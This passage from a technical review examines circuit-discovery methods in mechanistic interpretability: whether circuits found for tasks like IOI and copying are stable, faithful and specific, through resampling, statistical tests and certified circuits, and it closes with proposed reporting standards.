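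Some of this has a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads pass on which position to avoid. That position is the first name in one order and the second in the other, so a single position signal that takes opposite values would also produce a negative similarity, and most people would call that one mechanism. This probably doesn't explain the groups, though, because the grouping was based on which components wrote in which directions, and a signal that only changed sign should have counted as shared. The sparse autoencoder feature that mattered for IOI only when the repeated name came first also suggests that name order makes a real difference.

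The descriptions of the signals are weaker evidence. A language model wrote them after reading the contexts in which each signal was strongest, so they have the same problems as any label based on top-activating examples. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if a judge model matched its description to those contexts significantly more often than to random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

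### Shared heads across languages and tasks

Franco and colleagues found the same pattern of shared heads and different signals when they translated IOI into Spanish, French and Portuguese. The multilingual model they used, mGPT, reused many of the same components in English and the three other languages. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. Some signals are therefore common to all four languages and others are specific to one.

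The more distantly related two languages were, the more their circuits differed. Circuit differences had a correlation of 0.83 with differences in grammar and 0.88 with distance on the language family tree, and the correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B. But four languages give only six pairs, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Spanish and Portuguese also have many similar-looking words, which could make their circuits more alike for reasons unrelated to how the model finds the name.

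Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) had already found heads shared between quite different tasks in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, they compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task whose prompts list three objects with their colours and ask for the colour of one. When they kept the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same. The heads that copied the right name into the answer on IOI were largely the ones that copied the right colour on Colored Objects.

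The tasks differ in how the model controls what those heads copy. On IOI, inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong name, while on Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right colour by carrying the name of the object in question to the last token. Blocking the content gatherers from attending to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give.

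The inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects too, but they attended to all the colours and so did not help. When Merullo and colleagues forced them and a negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This isn't a fair measure of what the model can do, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. Making the negative mover head attend to the wrong colours was almost bound to help, and that change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

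The inhibition heads provide better evidence, since they work mainly through other heads. Changing only those heads raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the copying heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. So the connection between inhibition heads and copying heads works on both tasks, but the model uses it effectively on only one, which a list of shared heads would not show.

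### Copying rare words and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined whether circuits can look different while the computation stays the same. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. Induction heads do this kind of copying, and the rule is the same for any words.

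Each of four prompt sets drew all its words from one frequency band, based on how often the words appear in the Pythia models' training data. A fifth set mixed words from all the bands. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across bands. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew three samples per set and ran a circuit search on each sample, which gave 75 circuits. The search, called ACDC, resample-ablates edges one at a time and discards those whose effect on the output is below a threshold.

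The circuits depended on word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands, and the gap was too consistent to be chance. In the four larger models, rare words also gave larger circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for rare words contained 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words.

To test whether the extra edges had a specialized role, the researchers started with the edges found in all five sets, added those found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved. If the added edges specifically handled rare words, they should have improved accuracy much more on rare words than on others.

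| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Improvement on own band (points) | Improvement on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The band-specific edges helped almost as much on the other bands as on their own. They were useful, since the same number of random edges improved accuracy by at most 2.8 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term phantom specialisation for circuits that look specialised but whose differences don't correspond to different computations.

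Most of the differences between circuits appear even when the search is repeated on the same frequency band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches on the same band. Yet each circuit worked as well on the other samples from its band as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the models. Changing the band lowered the overlap only from 0.385 to 0.366. A researcher who ran one search per band would have seen two very different circuits and might have attributed the whole difference to word frequency.

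In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five sets recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, because the search does not keep the same route each time when several are available. Edges found in at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The 70-million-parameter model was too inaccurate on the task for a stable estimate.

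In Pythia-1.4B, whole circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. That is plausible, but it also means that some edges matter more for rare words than for common ones. The asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models on a second task, in which they had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject.

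### Whether the tests could have missed a difference

A transfer test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference when one exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired only copying and disabling MLPs impaired only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the network.

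The same search and comparison detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two separate mechanisms. But one rule relies on heads and the other on MLPs, which is about as separate as mechanisms can be, so the control doesn't show that the tests would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts.

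Small differences are also hard to rule out. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The band-specific edges did have an own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in all five models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues think the ablation method caused this advantage, because it disappeared when they used zero ablation. However, zero ablation reduced the three largest models almost to chance, which left little room for an advantage to appear. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in those three models it was larger than before, at 4.8 to 6.9 points. The results rule out a large difference between bands but not a small one.

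In another test, the researchers ran a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the last word with the stream from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model now gave the second prompt's answer. Models with more than 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked just as often as swaps within the same band.

This evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests because the swaps worked best late in the network, where the stream may already contain the answer. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the best layer was the last. The test shows that the models store answers from different bands in the same form, but not that they computed those answers in the same way.

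One difference between frequency bands appeared in the full models as well as in the circuits. Using the logit lens, the researchers found that the models settled on rare words later than on common ones. The gap was about 6% of the network's depth in Pythia-70M and 29%, or seven of 24 layers, in Pythia-1.4B. The cause is unknown. The same computation could be taking longer to produce a clear answer for rare words, but the gap shows that frequency affects more than which edges a circuit search keeps.

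### Keeping connections that the search rejected

What researchers count as part of a circuit determines whether they can see these differences. Suppose a search selects three of the 200 connections that leave a head. An edge-level evaluation keeps those three and ablates the other 197, while a source-level evaluation keeps all 200 because the head is in the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the edges common to all five sets at both the edge level and the source level. Accuracy was higher at the source level, by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 in Pythia-1.4B. This shared core is incomplete by design. The full circuits had much less room to improve because they already retained most of the model's accuracy. Still, source-level evaluation can make a fragment that barely works at the edge level look almost complete, because it restores connections that the search rejected.

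Cutting the extra connections can also raise the score, as Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit. In both cases, the score depends partly on connections outside the circuit.

Source-level evaluation also makes circuits look more alike. Two circuits that include different edges from the same heads become identical when the evaluation keeps every outgoing edge from those heads. Comparisons that count heads, such as the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects, have the same limitation.

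### Many circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that handle the same inputs but share as few edges as possible. They found one circuit for IOI, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, with everything else zero-ablated. The circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the edges in either one. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges.

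The result held on the other standard tasks the researchers tried, where overlaps ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%. More searches did not converge on a common core either, with only 11 edges in every circuit after 20 searches on IOI. Other methods were also unstable. ACDC found different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it considered the heads in a layer, and a gradient-based method found different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

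Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation. In support, they argue mathematically that if each edge adds a roughly independent amount to the answer's score, there are so many possible sets of edges that many different sets will add up to nearly the same total. Small differences between these totals won't change the model's answer as long as the right answer leads by a clear margin.

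The argument and the experiments show that many circuits can do the task, but not that the model uses them all. When the researchers removed the edges of one IOI circuit and kept everything else, including more than 1,000 edges of the other circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing. If the two were independent mechanisms, the other circuit should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both, or the rest of the model interferes with one circuit when the other is missing.

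Their smallest circuit has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It ranks the right name above the wrong one 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which normally makes the right name less likely on IOI.

The ablation probably explains this reversal. The three edges carry information about which words are in the prompt but none for deciding where to attend, so the head should attend to every word equally. It then lowers the score of each word it attends to, and lowers "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. The circuit would get the right answer by penalising repeated words, even though the head does something quite different in the full model. A circuit can evidently perform a task well without explaining how the model does it.

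Another of their results supports this. When one search method aimed only for the right answer, it found circuits for IOI with an overlap as low as 0.064. When it had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 0.340. Chen and colleagues think the stricter goal makes the circuits look more stable than they are, because it retains edges unrelated to the task. But a circuit is supposed to explain the model, and the circuits that matched the model more closely also resembled each other more, so some of the variety seems to come from using too loose a goal.

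### Comparing signals as well as connections

The case for prompt-specific mechanisms and the case for phantom specialisation could both be right. Models may use different signals for different sentence structures but the same mechanism for common and rare words. Changing the order of the names changes which position holds the answer, so something inside the model has to change too, whereas replacing a common word with a rare one leaves the copying rule the same. The transfer tests on rewordings also gave mixed results.

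Bayat Makou and colleagues also compare which components connect to which, while Franco and colleagues compare the signals sent through those connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues keep or remove each connection at every word in the prompt at once. If head 9.9 received its input from the same heads in both name orders but through different signals, only Franco and colleagues' comparison would show the difference. However, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, Franco and colleagues did not test whether the signals from one kind of prompt would work on another. Without such a test, the groups of IOI circuits could be another case of phantom specialisation, with interchangeable signals instead of interchangeable edges.

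Testing whether the signals transfer between name orders could decide between these possibilities. For each name order, researchers would use half of the prompts to find the directions that head 9.9 depends on. On the other half, they would remove everything except those directions from the head's input and measure how often the head still attended to the right name. They would then repeat the measurement with the directions from the opposite name order. The model would still supply the values along each direction, so a single position signal that only changes sign between name orders would correctly pass the test.

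If directions borrowed from the other name order worked as well as the prompt's own, the two groups would not represent two mechanisms. If they failed but directions from new prompts with the same name order worked, GPT-2 small would be using different signals for the two orders. Running ACC++ on the copying task would test the opposite claim, and Pythia-160M could be used because it is in both studies. If its signals for rare words failed to transfer to common ones, the comparison of edges would have missed a real difference.

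## Resampling, hypothesis tests and stability guarantees

In Pythia-1.4B, three searches on the same kind of copying prompt found circuits that shared only about a quarter of their edges but worked equally well on one another's prompts. Any result from a sample varies somewhat with the sample, which is why pollsters publish a margin of error. Circuit researchers also generalise from a few hundred prompts to a much larger population, but seldom report how much the circuit would change with another sample.

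### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a problem of estimation. A search scores each edge on each prompt, averages the scores over the sample, and applies a selection rule to the averages. The score of edge $e$ on a clean prompt $x$ with corrupted version $x'$ is

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

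$M_e$ is the value that the edge carries on a given prompt, and $Y$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. This is patching applied to a single edge. Researchers want the average score over every prompt of the kind they are studying. They have only the average over their sample, $\hat{S}(e)$, and they build the circuit from that:

$$C = \mathcal{A}(\{\hat{S}(e)\}, \Lambda)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the selection rule and $\Lambda$ stands for its settings, such as how many edges to keep.

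Edge scores vary a lot between prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on the IOI and greater-than tasks, and the standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half its mean. Many searches use edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster approximation that estimates each edge's effect from gradients. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging reduces this variation, but the selection rule can magnify what is left. Suppose two edges have true averages of 0.104 and 0.100, and the circuit has room for only one. If the standard deviations are half the means and the sample has 100 prompts, each sample average will typically be off by about 0.005. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will then have the higher sample average about 29% of the time, or 39% if the standard deviations equal the means. A circuit with hundreds of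 edges may have many such near-ties at its cutoff.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error from a single dataset. They drew prompts from the dataset at random, with replacement, until they had a new dataset of the same size. Some prompts then appear several times, and about 37% of the originals don't appear. They made 100 such datasets for each model and task and ran EAP-IG on each one, a refinement of EAP that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. For comparison, they also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts.

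Besides IOI and greater-than, the tests covered subject-verb agreement (SVA), where the model has to continue a phrase like "The keys" with a plural verb. In the table, disagreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| Task | Model | Edge overlap, bootstrap | Disagreement, bootstrap | Edge overlap, new datasets | Disagreement, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
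| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 18% |
| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | 74% |

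The average overlap was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But new datasets also contain sampling noise, and two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. The experiments therefore probably differed in some other way, such as dataset size or make-up. Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in one experiment and 15% in the other, and resampling alone is unlikely to explain that gap.

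The paraphrasing result also looks better than it should because the researchers did not paraphrase SVA, where the Llama circuits do worst. Average disagreement falls from 44% with the bootstrap to 30% with new datasets and 15% with paraphrases, but without SVA the three figures are 38%, 16% and 15%.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only GPT-2 small on SVA meets this threshold. The paper reports a KL divergence of exactly zero for that case, which would rule out any disagreement between the circuits and the model, yet they disagree on 8% of prompts.

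A fixed minimum overlap also penalizes small circuits. With EAP-IG's usual settings, the IOI circuit for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had seven edges. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in a single edge overlap by 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the minimum. These Llama circuits also gave a different answer from the model on most prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits are better evidence, because they matched the model on 89% of prompts and still overlapped by only 0.67.

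### Changing the settings

Changing a search's settings can also change the circuit it finds on the same data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of EAP and its variants on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median one. On greater-than, the least similar circuit had 10 edges and shared three of them with the 28-edge median circuit, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. On IOI, the least similar circuit shared one edge with the median.

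Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the searches all drew on the same 1.4% of the model. The circuits agreed much less within that 1.4%, where 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and only a handful in more than 80%. As the researchers acknowledge, edge overlap counts every edge equally, so it can't show whether that handful accounts for most of the circuits' performance.

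The choice of corrupted prompt can also change the circuit. When the researchers corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, different noise strengths gave different circuits. They recommend trying a range of strengths to see which parts of a circuit remain.

More prompts would reduce the sampling error, but if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, no number of prompts would be enough to identify a single one. The instability in these experiments could come from such equally good circuits, from small samples or from noisy approximations, and the experiments do not separate these causes.

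### A better approximation, and rewordings again

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tries to reduce the part that comes from the approximation. EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ steps and scores an activation $a$ by its total change times its average gradient:

$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

$M$ is the output measure and $x^k$ the input after $k$ steps. This goes wrong when the activation changes unevenly. Suppose it goes from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and from 1 to 10 in the second, and the output follows it one for one in the first step and ignores it in the second. The activation has contributed 1 to the output, but EAP-IG gives it 10 × 0.5, or 5. The paper's own method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during that step:

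$$I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a} \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

In the example this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 9 = 1, the correct value. To test whether CEAP is more stable, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, but were not consistently more faithful. So a poor approximation causes some of the instability, but a better approximation cannot remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in the exact scores.

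The paper's results were worse for rewordings. When the researchers found a separate circuit for each SVA prompt in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. In one case, they took the circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the right form of the verb 0.12 more probability than the wrong form, but the circuit gave it 0.22 less than the wrong form. Training a model with most of its weights set to zero tends to produce smaller circuits, but it did not make them more consistent across templates. On a code-completion task, circuits for different templates overlapped by 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable dense one.

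The researchers argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task has endless possible templates, but this goes further than their evidence. Circuits with low overlap may still perform the same computation, and the failed transfer involved only one pair of prompts. A circuit found on one prompt also includes whatever is specific to that prompt. Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts and found an overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing.

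### Two ways to average unfaithfulness

The same paper argues that some of the worst failures on individual prompts come from the formula. For prompt $n$, let $Q_M^n$ be the change in the model's output measure between the corrupted and clean prompts, and $Q_C^n$ the change in the circuit's. The unfaithfulness on that prompt is

$$U^n = \left| 1 - \frac{Q_C^n}{Q_M^n} \right|$$

There are two ways to get a figure for a set of $N$ prompts. One averages the unfaithfulness of the prompts, and the other adds up the changes before dividing:

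$$U_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n U^n \qquad\qquad U_{\text{sums}} = \left| 1 - \frac{\sum_n Q_C^n}{\sum_n Q_M^n} \right|$$

They can disagree enormously when the model barely responds to one of the prompts. Here are two invented ones:

| Prompt | Model's change | Circuit's change | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.02 | −0.38 | 0.40 | 20 |

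The circuit misses by 0.40 both times, but on B the formula divides the miss by 0.02, giving an unfaithfulness of 20. This raises the average unfaithfulness to 10.05, which suggests a useless circuit. The ratio of sums is 3.22/4.02, or about 0.80, so the unfaithfulness by that measure is 0.20.

The real data followed this pattern. One SVA prompt had an unfaithfulness of about 20, while most prompts from its template scored low. The model's own change was generally close to zero on prompts with very high unfaithfulness, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The researchers therefore call the extreme scores an artefact of dividing by a small number. These correlations mostly held across templates, tasks and circuit sizes in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, though many were not statistically significant.

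They also suggest a reason besides the division why a small response makes the score worse. When the model responds more strongly to a prompt, the extra contribution comes mainly from its most important edges, while the minor edges contribute about the same amount. The minor edges that the search left out therefore make up a larger share of the total on a prompt with a weak response.

They prefer the ratio of sums, partly because misses on weak prompts affect it less and partly because searches also add up scores over prompts. But, as with Wang and colleagues' score for IOI, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Reporting the average absolute size of the raw gap alongside the ratio would reveal these errors.

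The paper calls the variation between prompts "largely benign", which is fair for the extreme ratios. That description doesn't apply to the failures on sentences about kisses and necklaces, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured those with KL divergence, which doesn't divide by the model's response.

### Three strict tests

A circuit can be stable and still be a poor explanation. Shi and colleagues turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests and ran them on six circuits. Two are hard-coded in models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuits are known in advance. The other four come from trained models: IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, docstring in a four-layer transformer, and an induction circuit in a two-layer one.

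*Equivalence* means that the circuit should do better than the model about as often as it does worse. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score on a prompt minus the model's, the hypothesis under test is

$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1$$

*Independence* means that removing the circuit should leave nothing relevant to the task. The researchers ablated the circuit, scored the rest of the model on each prompt, and tested whether those scores were statistically related to the full model's. For the test, they shuffled the full model's scores many times and counted how often the shuffled scores showed a stronger relationship than the real ones.

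*Minimality* means that the circuit should have no unnecessary edges. To estimate the effect of removing an unnecessary edge, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed an edge from them. Each of the circuit's own edges should have a larger effect when removed than 90% of these added edges do. Because a circuit has many edges to test, the researchers require stronger evidence before calling any one of them unnecessary.

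| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded: proportion of a token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hard-coded: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The original table shows these results as ticks and crosses, but its caption appears to reverse their meaning when it defines a tick as a rejected hypothesis. All three hypotheses describe the ideal circuit, so rejecting one counts against the circuit. The p-values for independence confirm this, since induction has a tick with 0.669, which is too high to reject the hypothesis, and IOI has a cross with 0.01.

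Another reason to doubt the docstring circuit's pass is that an appendix contradicts the main text and the table. It states that only the induction and hard-coded circuits are minimal, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stood out from the random ones.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 3 above the model on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest would pass. The trained circuits did better than the model on 3% (induction) to 24% (IOI) of prompts. The hard-coded circuits always tie with their models, so the researchers could not run the test on them and counted them as passing.

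Passing a test means only that the test found no problem, and a test is less likely to find one when it has little data. The induction circuit's dataset had 40 passages of text. The circuit's measured dependence on the full model rounds to 0.001, the same as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which both failed the independence test. The induction circuit may therefore have passed because its sample was small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real flaw.

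### Comparing with random circuits

A circuit that fails a strict test can still have value, so Shi and colleagues also compared the four trained circuits with random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random ones with 30%. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a random circuit can have most of the model's edges and still lack one that the task needs. But the results do rule out that any subgraph of the right size would do.

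Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include edges from the circuit being tested, this held for all but docstring. For IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit, though only with resample ablation and not with zero ablation. A fully resample-ablated model gives its answer to the corrupted prompt, whereas a partly ablated one mixes signals from two prompts and could do worse. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

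They also removed edges from each circuit, starting with the least important. The Greater-than circuit could lose about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit about a fifth, with little change in faithfulness.

### Voting on each component

Resampling should mostly affect components near the cutoff, which suggests leaving out any component that isn't selected consistently across samples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) does this and gives a mathematical guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, runs an ordinary search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it and excludes it if more than $\tau$ reject it, with an allowance for having only 1,000 runs. Otherwise it abstains, and the component is left out of the final circuit.

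The guarantee follows from counting runs. With $p$ = 0.6, any given example is missing from 60% of the runs, so replacing it can change at most the other 40%. A component that more than 95% of the runs selected would keep more than 55% even if it lost all of those. With $r$ changes, a share $p^r$ of the runs contain none of the changed examples, and the component keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r)$ is at least 0.5. This gives the number of edits that the guarantee covers:

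$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

An edit adds, deletes or replaces one example. With the settings the researchers used for images, $p$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.95, the formula gives $r$ = 1. The largest $r$ they report is 59, which the formula gives for $p$ = 0.99. At that setting, each run uses only about 1% of the examples, so the dataset has to be large.

Anani and colleagues say that the decision about a component will not change, but this arithmetic seems to guarantee only that the majority vote will stay the same, not the exact contents of the circuit. A component selected in 96% of runs could fall to 56% after one edit. That is still a majority, but it is well below the 95% threshold, so repeating the whole procedure on the edited dataset would lead to abstention.

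### Certified circuits on unfamiliar data

Most of their tests use image classifiers. For each of 100 classes in the ImageNet collection of photographs, they found a circuit in the network ResNet-101, then measured how often the circuit correctly classified new images of that class. Four of the test sets contain unusual images, such as corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) or photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify (ImageNet-A).

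| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, containing 27% to 42% of the network's components, compared with 40% to 70% for the uncertified circuits. Pictures of what the neurons respond to suggest that the certified circuit for digital watches kept neurons for watch faces, while many of the neurons the vote removed responded to hands and wrists.

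These accuracies do not measure faithfulness. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The circuits also score far above the full network, which is right 7% of the time on ImageNet-A, so a circuit that is right 94% of the time is not reproducing its behaviour. The results are evidence that the circuits contain features of the right class, and that fewer of the remaining features favour other classes.

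Anani and colleagues applied the vote to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, where the main benefit was smaller circuits. On shifted prompts, the certified circuits were at least as accurate as the ordinary ones, with 40% fewer edges for IOI and 80% fewer for greater-than. On a harder version of IOI, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit and 79% for the model, but it was only 2% smaller than the ordinary circuit. The researchers tried several values of $p$ and $\tau$ for each language task and reported the best results, so these figures may overstate the benefit.

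They also searched for circuits again on each set of unusual images. The certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did, except on ImageNet-O, where both varied widely.

The guarantee does not extend to any of these shifts. Rewording a thousand IOI prompts takes a thousand edits, far more than the largest $r$. The guarantee also does not help if the whole dataset has the same bias. For example, if every photograph of a watch also shows a wrist, every run will select the wrist neurons. The guarantee covers only one search method with one set of settings, so a different ablation could give a different certified circuit. Like the proofs in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, it does not show that the explanation of what the components do is correct.

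### What a full report would state

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library that runs several of these checks together. It includes 13 search methods, and a single command runs six diagnostics to assess whether a circuit is faithful, stable and robust. The developers chose several diagnostics over a single score because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. By their count, none of the six other tools they compare supports more than two of the diagnostics.

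The CircuitKIT paper also describes EAP-IG's circuits as highly stable across resampled data, which seems to contradict Méloux and colleagues. This may be partly because CircuitKIT stores scores for whole components or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compared edges, which is stricter. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to components, neurons or edges.

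Taken together, the tests suggest that a full report of a circuit would state:

- the source and number of the prompts, and the wordings they include
- the search method and all its settings, with the number of other configurations the researchers tried
- the ablation, whether it cuts edges or whole components, and the score under at least one alternative
- the faithfulness formula, including whether it averages before or after dividing, along with the average raw gap
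- a high percentile of the error, from a sample large enough to support it, and a description of the prompts beyond it
- the average overlap across 100 or more bootstrap samples, the size of the circuits, and whether each circuit works on the other samples
- the faithfulness of random circuits of the same size, and the share of edges that the circuit can lose without getting worse
- the results on other wordings, using a circuit that the researchers fixed beforehand

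Most of this work requires only computing time. Anani and colleagues report that reusing calculations let them do 1,000 runs in about 2.4 times the time of a single search. Describing what the failing prompts have in common is harder to automate, because somebody has to read them.
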